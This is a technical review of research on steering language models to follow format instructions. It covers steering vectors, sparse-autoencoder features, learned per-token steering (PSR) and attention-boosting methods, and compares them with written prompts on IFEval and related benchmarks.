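A steering vector has meaning only relative to the model whose activations produced it, so one from a tuned model would not necessarily work in its base model. But the tuned model starts out as a copy of the base model, and Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier research that found instruction tuning changes the weights very little and mostly strengthens existing mechanisms. If so, a direction that represents "all lowercase" in the tuned model should represent much the same thing in the base model.

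That explains why the vectors transfer, but not why they would work better than the base model's own. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that tuned models may represent instructions more effectively because they are better at following them. A base model that reads "Do not use any commas" may treat it as one more sentence to continue, so its activations would contain little about writing without commas. Ye and colleagues later found that good vectors capture what a model is about to do, which fits this explanation. The larger base model may have had better vectors than the smaller one, but two models are too few to tell whether size is the reason. Chance in the choice of layers may also have affected the results, since each validation score is based on so few prompts.

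The practical use is limited, because anyone who has the tuned model can usually run it instead. Stolfo and colleagues are more interested in combining skills, for example by adding vectors from several models, each tuned for a different domain, to one base model. They did not try this.

The experiment also provides little evidence about transfer between model families, because each vector moved between two models of the same size that shared most of their learned structure. Phi-3 and Mistral were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the same direction to represent the same thing in both. A vector also cannot be added to a model whose residual stream has a different number of dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues propose learning a transformation that maps one model's activations onto another's as future work.

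## Which instructions can a single vector carry, and which can it not?

A single vector works best for an instruction that asks for the same thing throughout the answer, such as writing in lowercase. It does worse when the required text belongs in only one place, or when the instruction includes a detail that changes from prompt to prompt, such as the wording of a closing sentence.

Steering works much better for some instructions than for others. Stolfo and colleagues found that it was much less effective than a written instruction on average across all format instructions. But when the instruction was to answer in all lowercase or all capitals, Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B followed it more often with steering alone than with the written instruction alone.

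### Do instructions have directions?

For a vector to carry an instruction, the instruction must change the model's activations in much the same way whatever the query. The similarity between different queries that share an instruction suggests that it often does. The tokens that each vector makes more likely also tend to fit the instruction, as the JSON vector's opening brace does. Other vectors from Phi-3 favour these:

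| Vector | Tokens with high scores |
|---|---|
| Highlighted text | asterisks |
| Bullet list | bullet signs, asterisks |
| Quotation marks | opening and closing quotation marks |
| All capitals | "PRO", "TH", "FOR", "AND" |
| All lowercase | "lower", "lowest", "russ" |
| German | "die", "im", "dies" |

The match only roughly predicts how well a vector will steer. The lowercase vector was among the most effective, even though a model doesn't need the words "lower" and "lowest" to write in lowercase.

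Stolfo and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the difference for each pair of prompts before averaging, at layer 20 of Phi-3. This method draws points with thousands of dimensions on a flat page while trying to keep close neighbours together. If an instruction changes the activations in the same way for every query, its points should form a cluster. The table compares the plot with the number of models, out of four, in which the validation search found a layer where steering helped without the written instruction.

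| Instruction | Points in the plot | Models with a useful layer |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | distinct cluster | 4 |
| All lowercase | distinct cluster | 4 |
| All capitals | close to "some words in capitals" | 4 |
| Some words in capitals | close to "all capitals" | 4 |
| Quotation marks around the answer | distinct cluster | 3 |
| JSON | distinct cluster | 1 |
| Title in angle brackets | distinct cluster | 1 |
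| Given closing sentence | scattered | 0 |
| One of three fixed answers | scattered | 0 |

Both scattered instructions failed in every model, probably because differences that point in different directions mostly cancel out when averaged. But a distinct cluster did not guarantee success, as the JSON and title instructions show. A cluster is evidence that the model represents the instruction consistently, but weaker evidence that adding the average difference will make the model follow it. The comparison is rough, since the plot covers one layer of one model and each search used eight prompts.

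A likely reason for the failures with JSON and titles is that the right token depends on its position in the answer. A lowercase answer needs lowercase letters throughout, so adding the same vector can help at every token. A JSON answer needs an opening brace, then keys, colons and values, then a closing brace, and one misplaced brace makes it invalid. A title needs angle brackets at each end and ordinary text between them. Stolfo and colleagues add the vector at every token, and the title vector sometimes made the model write runs of brackets such as `<<<`. The models wrote titles almost perfectly when the prompt asked for them, so the vector failed to bring out an ability they already had.

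### Is there one direction for all instructions?

Each of these vectors serves one instruction. A direction for following instructions in general would be more useful, because new requests would not need new vectors. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (ICLR 2025) looks for something close to this. It searches for a direction in the model's representation of the prompt that separates cases where the model goes on to comply from cases where it fails, rather than comparing prompts with and without an instruction.

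A direction in the models' representations predicts whether they will follow an instruction, even on tasks not used to find it, but it does not predict this well for new types of instruction. Moving the representations along this direction also made the models comply more often than moving them in a random direction, so it has some influence on the answer.

A prompt's position along this direction depended more on how the prompt was phrased than on how difficult the task or instruction was. This may help explain why rewording a prompt can fix a failure without changing the prompt's meaning. For steering, the direction's failure on new types of instruction matters more, because it suggests that a vector that improves compliance with one kind of instruction may not help with another. A study with more kinds of instruction might still find a more general direction.

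### Building a vector from simpler features

A direction for one instruction may itself combine several simpler ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. For any one activation, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. People can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

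*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used existing sparse autoencoders to find the features behind an instruction. It tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on five instructions: three to translate (into French, English or Chinese), one to summarise and one to include a keyword. Translating and summarising are tasks rather than constraints on another task, so the results may not carry over to format instructions.

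For each instruction they wrote six versions in several languages, because a vector from one wording had hardly worked for another. They then compared 800 prompts with and without the instruction, and scored each feature by the share of pairs in which it was active only when the instruction was present. To steer, they multiplied each of the 15 highest-scoring features by its average activity in prompts with the instruction, and added the sum to the residual stream.

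Steering with a single feature did not work. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature gave an accuracy of zero on "Translate the sentence to French" when used alone, even though it was active on the names of languages, on "translation", and on the words "to" and "from". Accuracy stayed near zero with up to five features, began to rise at about ten, peaked at 15 and fell as the number approached 30.

He and colleagues conclude that one high-level concept cannot represent an instruction, but their result does not rule out using a single vector. In their main experiments the strength of each feature is fixed, so the weighted sum of the 15 features is the same vector for every prompt. Their result is evidence that the useful direction is a mixture of features, and that a researcher who picks the single feature whose label fits best will probably miss it. In some models the mixture also has to be fairly exact.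 The Gemma vectors kept working when He and colleagues shifted every strength by up to one standard deviation, but the Llama vectors kept working only when the shifts were at most a tenth of that.

Even the best mixture seldom produced a proper translation. At the peak, strict accuracy on French was about 0.25 and loose accuracy about 0.7. Both terms are defined differently here than in IFEval. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and the loose score includes those that contain words from the instruction but don't fully follow it. For example, given an English sentence about a divorce, one steered model wrote "French Translation: Please translate the translation into French", which counted as a loose success. The strict score is therefore the better measure of whether the vector worked.

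He and colleagues took their features from the last layer, where steering worked best. In Gemma 2 2B, loose accuracy fell from 0.64 at the last layer to 0.33 at the one before, and features from earlier layers produced repetitive text. Stolfo and colleagues steered the same model at layers well before the last. The choice of layer may explain the many loose successes. A vector added at the last layer acts almost directly on the scores for the next word. It can easily make "French" and "translation" more likely, but the model has no later layers to compute the translation itself.

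### Instructions with arguments

Many instructions contain an argument, a detail that the user fills in. The argument is the number six in "Use exactly six bullet points" and the quoted sentence in "End with 'Hope you agree with me'". Averaging over many pairs of prompts largely removes the argument, along with the effects of the individual queries. A vector built from requests for many different closing sentences can at most represent "end with some particular sentence", without specifying which one.

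If so, the vector should help mainly when the prompt supplies the argument. The validation searches of Stolfo and colleagues fit this for two of the five format instructions that take arguments:

| Instruction | Models with a useful layer, not in prompt | Models with a useful layer, in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Given closing sentence | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Given number of sections | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
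| Given number of bullet points | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Given number of highlighted sections | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Given number of words in capitals | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The other three are easier to satisfy without knowing the argument than a specified closing sentence, which a model can't produce by chance. Requests for highlights and capitals often set a minimum, such as "at least 3", so a model that highlights freely will usually pass. An exact number of bullet points is harder, but a model that writes a list will sometimes match it by chance, while one that writes paragraphs never will.

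Heyman and Vandeputte scored their rerun of the original method a second time without these five types. The table gives the gain in accuracy from steering, in percentage points, when the prompt left out the instruction:

| Model | All types | Without the five types |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 17.1 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.5 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 28.7 |

When instructions that take arguments are excluded, the gains are larger in every model, so steering helped less with those instructions. But most of the increase comes from the unsteered models, which pass fewer of the remaining checks by luck. The exclusion raised the steered models' accuracy by at most 5 points, to between 22.5% and 39.9%. Missing arguments are therefore only part of the reason these vectors fall short of written instructions.

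One remedy is to build a separate vector for each argument, as Stolfo and colleagues do for keywords. This is practical for a word, which needs only 20 queries, and for a small set of numbers. However, vectors for exact lengths may represent "short" and "long" better than they distinguish four sentences from five. In a t-SNE plot of Phi-3's layer 12, the vectors for one to five sentences lie roughly in order between the general vectors for brief and long answers, but those for three or more sentences cluster at the long end. The other remedy is to leave the argument in the prompt and use the vector only to reinforce the instruction.

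*RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests steering without written instructions on five constraints. Changing the capitalisation and avoiding certain punctuation need no argument, while inserting an exact string requires the string as an argument. The other two constraints concern the length of the answer and the type of its final sentence. All five use the same questions, so they are easier to compare than the IFEval instructions, which each have their own set of prompts.

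### Why vectors for forbidden words backfire

Stolfo and colleagues exclude a word by subtracting the vector for including it, because vectors built from prompts that forbid a word often promote it. These are some of the tokens that such vectors favoured at layer 30 of Phi-3:

| Forbidden word | Tokens with high scores |
|---|---|
| fish | "fish", "Fish", "aqu", "marine" |
| Europe | "European", "Europe" |
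| books | "books", "Books", "book" |
| water vapor | "water", "Water", "agua" |
| urbanization | "urban", "Urban", "rural" |
| adult | "youth", "Child", "Children" |
| hypothesis | "instead", "Instead", "invece" |

The last two rows are exceptions. The vector for "adult" favours words for the young, and the vector for "hypothesis" favours the word "instead" in English and Italian. Such vectors might help a model find an alternative.

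A simple model shows how the reversal could arise. Suppose that a request about a word changes the activations in two ways. Mentioning the word adds a part $\mathbf{m}$, which makes the word more likely, and asking for the word adds a part $\mathbf{r}$, which does the same. If forbidding the word reverses only the second part, the two vectors are

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{include}} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{r}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{exclude}} = \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{r}$$

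Suppose $\mathbf{m}$ raises the word's score by 5 and $\mathbf{r}$ raises it by 2. Adding the exclusion vector then raises the score by 3, because the mention has a larger effect than the prohibition. Subtracting the inclusion vector lowers the score by 7, because both parts now reduce it.

Stolfo and colleagues found on their validation prompts that subtracting the inclusion vector gave consistently higher accuracy than adding the exclusion vector, and a better balance between accuracy and repetitive text. But subtraction may also discourage words the user did not forbid. If the inclusion vector for "fish" also favours words like "marine", subtracting it will make those words less likely too.

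Written prohibitions can also backfire. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies this in Qwen 2.5 7B with 2,500 prompts, each with one natural single-word answer that the model must avoid. A written prohibition has to name the word, so the model must overcome the effect of the mention. Subtracting a vector avoids this problem when the prompt does not contain the word.

### When one direction cannot reproduce the prompt

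Heyman and Vandeputte tested the limits of a single direction more directly. They had a model answer a prompt containing a written instruction, then ran the same answer through the model with the instruction removed from the prompt. The difference between the two runs' activations at each token of the answer is the instruction's effect at that token. They then trained a replacement for the instruction that could vary in strength from token to token but had to use one direction in each layer.

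A single vector whose strength can vary by token can exactly copy an instruction's effect on the activations if the instruction always pushes them along one line. If it pushes them along different lines at different tokens, no choice of strengths can copy the effect exactly. For example, suppose an instruction changes the activation by (10, 0) at one token and by (0, 10) at another. A vector in the direction (1, 0) can copy the first change but none of the second. No direction can remove more than half of the total squared error. With ten tokens whose changes are equally large and at right angles to each other, no direction can remove more than a tenth.

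For several types of instruction in IFEval, training barely reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that the effect of these instructions is too complex for one direction per layer, and suggest allowing a few directions instead. Too little data may also have contributed, since some instructions could have as few as 20 training examples.

A direction can sometimes produce the instructed behaviour without copying the prompt's effect on the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained replacements to make the correct answers more likely, without requiring the activations to match. With these, Phi-3 followed 69.0% of the instructions, compared with 48.8% with the replacements trained to copy activations. Both kinds used one direction per layer.

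Missing arguments do not explain this gap. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five instruction types that take arguments, the gap stayed at about 20 points in Phi-3 and persisted at 12 points in Gemma 2 2B and 8 in Mistral. In Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same accuracy with or without those types, so the limit may depend on the model as well as the instruction.

### Combining vectors

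Users often give several instructions at once. Stolfo and colleagues tested two combinations in Phi-3: a format instruction with a length limit, and an instruction to write in all lowercase with a ban on a particular word. Steering improved compliance with both instructions in each combination.

"Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering" adds each of the two vectors at the layer where it had worked best alone. For example, the length vector goes in at layer 12 and the vector for excluding a word at layer 28. The paper does not merge the vectors into one because earlier research had found that merged vectors mostly failed.

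The rule for setting coefficients shows one way in which vectors can interfere. Suppose that two format vectors with directions $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ act at the same layer, and that both coefficients come from the original activation $\mathbf{x}$. After both additions, the position along the first direction is

$$(\mathbf{x} + c_1\mathbf{u}_1 + c_2\mathbf{u}_2)\cdot\mathbf{u}_1 = \bar{z}_1 + c_2\,\mathbf{u}_1\cdot\mathbf{u}_2$$

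If the directions are at right angles, the last term is zero and the activation reaches its target $\bar{z}_1$. If $\mathbf{u}_1\cdot\mathbf{u}_2$ is −0.5 and $c_2$ is 40, the activation ends up 20 below the target. Adding the vectors at different layers partly avoids this problem, because the rule then computes the later coefficient from an activation that already includes the earlier vector's effect. The later vector can still undo some of that effect.

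The combinations that Stolfo and colleagues tested are fairly easy because their instructions seldom conflict. A shorter answer also has fewer places where an unwanted comma or capital letter can appear. Other pairs are harder to satisfy together. A JSON object with two or more entries needs commas, so "use JSON" and "do not use commas" together allow only the simplest objects. It is also hard to fit four sections into one sentence.

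Stolfo and colleagues expect problems with conflicting instructions but did not test any. IFEval would test them poorly, because Zhou and colleagues removed illogical combinations of instructions when they built it. Conflicts may also be harder to settle with vectors than in a prompt. A prompt can state which instruction takes priority or make an exception to one, but someone steering with two fixed vectors can only adjust their relative strength.

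## Can a steering vector match an instruction written in the prompt?

For most format instructions, a difference-in-means vector does much worse than a written instruction. Methods that learn how strongly to steer at each token come much closer to matching the written instruction, and on some instructions they do better. These methods help most when the instruction is also in the prompt.

### A written instruction as a form of steering

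A written instruction changes the model's activations too, so one can think of it as steering that the model performs on itself. Heyman and Vandeputte run the same answer through the model with and without the instruction in the prompt, so the instruction's effect at token $i$ of the answer is

$$\Delta_i = \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{with}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{without}}$$

where both activations come from the same layer. Adding $\Delta_i$ to the activation without the instruction gives exactly the activation with it. A written instruction is therefore equivalent to a steering method that uses a different vector at every token.

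A method that adds one vector everywhere could copy this only if every $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and length. In practice, the lengths differ a great deal. When Heyman and Vandeputte told Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the instruction strongly affected some tokens of the answer and had almost no effect on others. The strong effects tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. Many other tokens follow from the text so far. After "I completely con", for example, a model will almost certainly finish the word "concur", whatever the prompt asked for.

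These measurements are of personality traits, and the pattern may differ for format instructions. For example, a ban on commas matters wherever a comma could come next.

The coefficient rule of Stolfo and colleagues also varies by token, but it makes the largest changes to tokens whose activations are furthest from a target. These may not be the tokens that a written instruction changes.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely steering imitates a prompt. They divided the distance between the steered and prompted activations by the distance between the unsteered and prompted activations, so a ratio of 1 is no better than not steering. For sycophancy, steering with a constant vector at one layer gave a ratio above 1 at that layer, meaning it moved the activations further from the prompted ones. The ratio fell below 1 in later layers, so the model seems to have partly corrected for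 the crude intervention.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt exactly. They consider a single attention head and hold the rest of the model fixed. Let $a_t$ be the softmax numerator of the last prompt token and $v_t$ its value, and let $a_p$ and $v_p$ be the same quantities for a token that the user could add. Steering the existing token has the same effect as adding the new one if it changes the numerator and value of the existing token to

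$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

If the existing token has a numerator of 3 and a value of 10, and the new token would have a numerator of 1 and a value of 2, steering must give the existing token a numerator of 4 and a value of 8. The head's output is then the same as if the new token had been added. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a technical condition on the head's weights, one change to the existing token's activation produces both the required numerator and the required value.

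The match is exact for one query and some others like it, and gets worse as the queries from later tokens differ more from that one. In OLMo 3 7B, the error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens the steering imitated. A ten-word instruction should therefore be harder to copy with one change than a one-word instruction. The proof does not extend to a whole model, where a change at one layer alters the inputs to the next.

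### Learning a strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte designed a steering method that can push hard on some tokens and leave others alone. They call it a Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) model:

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \alpha\,\lambda(\mathbf{h}_i)\,\mathbf{z}, \qquad \lambda(\mathbf{h}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the steering direction, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ form a small probe that computes the steering strength from each activation. The coefficient $\alpha$ scales the intervention and equals 1 in the IFEval experiments. The ReLU operation takes the maximum of the probe's output and zero, which allows the probe to skip a token. If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$ is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the strengths are 3 and 0.

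The method has two versions. S-PSR steers at a single layer, while A-PSR steers at all layers, with a separate direction and probe for each layer.

To get training data for an instruction, Heyman and Vandeputte have the model answer queries with the instruction in the prompt. They discard answers that fail the IFEval check, and incoherent answers too if at least 20 examples would remain. They then remove the instruction from the prompts and train the direction and the probe either to match the activations produced with the instruction present or to make the successful answers as likely as possible.

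On IFEval, training for likelihood gave higher accuracy than matching the activations in every model, for both S-PSR and A-PSR. For personality traits, matching the activations usually worked better. At the same level of coherence, A-PSR trained this way expressed the traits slightly more strongly than a written prompt in two models and much more strongly in a third. The effect of a prompt may therefore be easier to copy for personality than for format.

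The benefit of varying the strength is clearest when steering acts at one layer. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors to maximize likelihood on the same data. With one-layer steering in Phi-3 Mini, the constant vector scored 11.6%, no better than the unsteered model, while S-PSR scored 62.8%. Constant vectors did much better when they acted at every layer, and in Mistral 7B they beat A-PSR (69.2% against 61.1%). When steering acts at many layers, the model may be able to redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the tokens where it is needed.

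*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) offers further evidence from a JSON task. The model had to copy a document into one field, then write two versions of it with opposite qualities, such as a negative and a positive one. No fixed coefficient worked for both versions, while coefficients that depended on the context did, with the same vectors. The fixed coefficients' failure was almost inevitable, since the two versions need opposite signs. But large fixed coefficients also broke the JSON, unlike the context-dependent ones.

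It is less clear which tokens to steer. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing them, with each limited to the same share of tokens. Steering the tokens least aligned with the target changed the model's behaviour most. Choosing tokens this way is closer to Stolfo and colleagues' approach than to copying a prompt, but the targets were qualities such as toxicity and sadness, not checkable instructions.

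### Results on IFEval

Heyman and Vandeputte tested PSR models on the same format instructions and the same four models that Stolfo and colleagues used. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over instruction types, with coherence in brackets. GPT-4.1 mini rated the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the answer was correct.

| Model | No instruction, no steering | Stolfo and colleagues' method, rerun | S-PSR | A-PSR | Written instruction, no steering |
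|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 (92.4) | 29.0 (86.5) | 62.8 (89.1) | 69.0 (85.4) | 72.5 (84.6) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 (94.3) | 39.1 (88.8) | 54.9 (89.5) | 68.7 (90.6) | 66.8 (88.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 (90.5) | 19.8 (89.8) | 62.7 (87.6) | 61.1 (84.1) | 61.8 (81.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 (96.6) | 30.8 (96.1) | 66.1 (95.5) | 71.9 (82.3) | 85.7 (94.8) |

S-PSR scored 1.4 to 3.2 times as high as the older method. Part of the gain comes from steering for more instructions, since Heyman and Vandeputte trained a PSR model for every instruction type, including those the older method skips, such as JSON in Phi-3.

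The written instruction lowered coherence too, by almost 8 points in Phi-3, so a drop in coherence does not necessarily mean that steering damaged the text. The judge may just rate an answer lower because it is in capitals or has no commas. S-PSR produced slightly more coherent text than the written instruction in all four models, but three of them followed fewer instructions with S-PSR.

A-PSR lost 12.5 points of coherence in Gemma 2 9B compared with the written instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte avoided this by training it to match activations instead, which raised coherence to 95.1 with almost no loss of accuracy (71.3%).

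### When steering beats the written instruction

On the full set, A-PSR came out ahead of the written instruction in Gemma 2 2B, and S-PSR did so in Mistral. Both leads were under two points, too small to mean much on 163 prompts. The comparison is also unfair to steering, because it includes the five types of instruction that need an argument. Without those types, the results were:

| Model | S-PSR | A-PSR | Written instruction |
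|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 69.7 (86.7) | 78.8 (81.7) | 67.6 (79.5) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.7 (88.8) | 77.6 (89.4) | 67.8 (86.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6 (87.6) | 68.7 (82.2) | 63.4 (79.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 (94.9) | 78.1 (82.6) | 85.4 (93.9) |

With five types excluded, S-PSR beats the written instruction in two models and A-PSR beats it in three, each time with higher coherence. A-PSR leads by 5 to 11 points in those three models. The written instruction did better on the five excluded types. If all languages count as one type, the two sets of averages imply that A-PSR scores about 49% to 62% on those five types and the written instruction about 59% to 86%.

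Steering can beat the prompts it learned from, probably because its training data is filtered. If a model follows a written instruction 65% of the time, the filter keeps only answers from that 65%, so the steering is trained only on answers that followed the instruction.

Gaining this advantage takes more work than writing a new instruction, which a user can do in seconds. Each type of instruction needs its own training run, and someone has to generate and check an answer to each training prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte rely on Stolfo and colleagues' data, which contain about 450 examples per type.

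The written instruction also clearly outperformed steering in Gemma 2 9B, the largest model and the best at following prompts. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but steering may be less useful as a replacement for prompting in models that already follow instructions well. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that prompting still works better on IFEval, although A-PSR beat it on AxBench, a test of steering towards 500 concepts.

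### Other comparisons on checkable instructions

Simple vectors can also beat a written instruction in a few cases. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) found that a difference-in-means vector made Gemma 2 9B answer in all lowercase 95.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the written instruction. Stolfo and colleagues had already seen the same advantage for lowercase in two other models, so it is probably real.

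Xie's JSON result of 97.6% without a written instruction is harder to accept. Every steered answer began with the word "fastjson", which makes the JSON invalid unless the check ignores it. Stolfo and colleagues had also found no layer at which a JSON vector helped this model without the instruction.

Targets that require exact text show the opposite pattern. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompts and vectors on goals at several levels of detail. A broad goal might be to sound enthusiastic, and the most specific version of it is to include the word "hooray". GPT-4.1 mini scored from 0 to 4 how well each answer met its goal. The ranges cover three models and three kinds of goal:

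| Goal | Difference-in-means | Trained vector | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad quality | 2.4–3.2 | 2.7–3.3 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Exact text | 0.0–0.4 | 0.7–2.3 | 1.9–3.0 |

Vectors did about as well as prompts for broad qualities, but for exact text, difference-in-means vectors almost never worked and trained vectors fell well short of the prompt in every model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports a similar difference among its 150 targets. It lists a consistently formal tone as very easy to steer in many cases, and exactly three bullet points as seemingly impossible.

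Steering can make a model worse at following instructions. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identifies a mechanism by which models comply with prompts that ask them to express certain values, and tests whether steering it also helps on IFEval. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and by more than half in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but rose slightly in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 28.5% to at most 30.4%. This is evidence against a general "compliance" vector, but because the steering was not specific to any of the instructions tested, it doesn't show that vectors built for one format would fail.

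Zhu and Zhu found that whether a steering vector or a written instruction works better can depend on what the model does by default. They asked four models to solve mathematics problems and end with the answer either in a box, a common notation for final answers, or in plain text. The written instruction worked well for boxed answers. For plain-text answers, difference-in-means vectors worked better than the instruction, probably because the instruction had to counteract the models' tendency to box their answers.

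In these experiments, steering for only one to five tokens, starting at the end of the prompt, was often enough to change the format of an answer that came after long reasoning. The effect must have persisted through either the stored activations or the text the model then wrote.

### Would a better-worded prompt close the gap?

Most of these comparisons use training data or a search over settings for the steering method but try only one wording of the prompt. Zhu and Zhu, for example, prompt the model to answer "in plain text" but never mention boxes. Adding "do not use a box" might have helped.

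Rewording prompts may not be enough to improve instruction-following. Kang and Kim rewrote the IFEval prompts to put the task and the instructions in separate, clearly marked parts, but the accuracy of unsteered Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 73.5%. This is only a weak test of rewording, because they rewrote the prompts to make steering easier, not to find the best wording.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tests prompts edited by an automatic optimiser. On 42 items from IFBench, another benchmark of checkable instructions, an edited prompt for GPT-4o mini fixed six failures and caused four new ones. McNemar's test gives a $p$-value of about 0.75, so the net gain of two could easily be chance. Running the same prompt twice changed one result, so most of the ten changes probably came from the new prompt. Rewording evidently changes which instructions a model follows, but it may not much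 increase how many it follows.

Adding examples looks more promising. Xu and colleagues put three pairs of good and bad answers in the prompt, and the score for exact text rose in seven of nine comparisons. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on goals about language features rose from 1.89 to 2.86. Users can also repeat the instruction or mark it.

None of these experiments tunes a prompt and trains a PSR model on the same 450 examples, then compares them on IFEval. A-PSR beats an ordinary prompt by 5 to 11 points on instructions without arguments, but the best possible prompt might erase that lead.

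### Reinforcing the instruction instead

A user who can write the instruction does not have to choose between the two. Heyman and Vandeputte also applied their steering with the instruction in the prompt. Accuracy is again in percent, with coherence in brackets:

| Model | Written instruction alone | With Stolfo and colleagues' method, rerun | With a trained constant vector, one layer | With S-PSR | With A-PSR |
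|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 (84.6) | 81.7 (79.3) | 78.9 (83.2) | 89.8 (82.2) | 82.8 (80.2) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 (88.6) | 79.0 (84.0) | 74.2 (87.1) | 83.2 (84.5) | 86.4 (84.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.5 (80.6) | 77.6 (77.3) | 85.5 (75.5) | 82.0 (76.0) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 (94.8) | 88.7 (94.6) | 91.5 (94.3) | 93.1 (94.6) | 87.6 (80.0) |

S-PSR raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points and removed about half or more of the failures in every model, including Gemma 2 9B, where no steering method could replace the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte had trained it on prompts without the instruction and had not designed it for prompts that included it. Coherence fell by between 0.2 points in Gemma 2 9B and 6 points in Mistral.

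The constant vectors had almost no effect in three of the four models without the written instruction, but they added between 6 and 16 points when it was present. A likely explanation is that the written instruction often brings the model close enough to complying that the vector's small effect is sufficient.

The written instruction also specifies any variable details, such as the number of bullet points, so vectors are more useful for reinforcing a written instruction than for replacing it. Replacing it makes sense mainly for a fixed format, such as all lowercase, that someone needs often enough to justify the training. Even then, keeping the instruction in the prompt takes only a few tokens and usually gives better results.

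## Does raising attention to the instruction work better?

Raising attention to a written instruction usually makes a model follow it more often. In the broadest test, the share of IFEval prompts on which models followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. It is unclear whether this works better than a steering vector, because only the attention methods seem to have received the written instruction in the main direct comparison.

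### Three ways to shift attention

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which reduces attention to everything except the instruction. It acts only in selected attention heads. There it multiplies the weight of every token outside the instruction span $S$ by a small number $\alpha$, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

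$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \in S \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin S} A_{ij}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. Because of the rescaling, this has the same effect as multiplying the instruction's weights by 100.

SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor published in 2025, steers every head, but only where the instruction's share of attention is below a target. Let $p_i$ be the share that token $i$ gives to the instruction, and $\tau$ the target, which they set to 10%. If $p_i$ is below $\tau$, SpotLight adds a bias to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax:

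$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log\frac{\tau}{p_i} \quad \text{for } j \in S$$

The further the share is below the target, the larger the bias.

InstABoost, by Guardieiro and colleagues, adds the same constant $B$ to the instruction's attention scores in every head and layer. They express its strength as the multiplier $M = e^B$ and use validation examples to choose a value between 1 and 20. A year earlier, *Pay Attention to What Matters* (Silva, de Domenico and colleagues, 2024) proposed GUIDE, which also adds a constant bias and lets users mark the important text with tags.

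All three methods multiply the instruction's weights relative to the rest of the text. They differ in the size of the multiplier and in the heads they change. If the instruction has a share $p$ before steering, its new share is

$$\text{PASTA: } \frac{p}{p + \alpha(1-p)} \qquad \text{SpotLight: } \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau - p} \qquad \text{InstABoost: } \frac{Mp}{Mp + 1 - p}$$

where the SpotLight formula applies if $p$ is below $\tau$. For an instruction that holds 5% of the attention, PASTA gives 0.05 / 0.0595, or about 84%, in the heads it steers. SpotLight gives 0.10 / 1.05, or about 9.5%. InstABoost with a multiplier of 10 gives 0.50 / 1.45, or about 34%. SpotLight ends up slightly below its target because raising the instruction's weights also raises the total that the softmax divides by.

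The methods also respond differently to the share a head starts with:

| Share before steering | PASTA, selected heads | SpotLight, 10% target | InstABoost, multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 84% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 96% | 20% | 71% |

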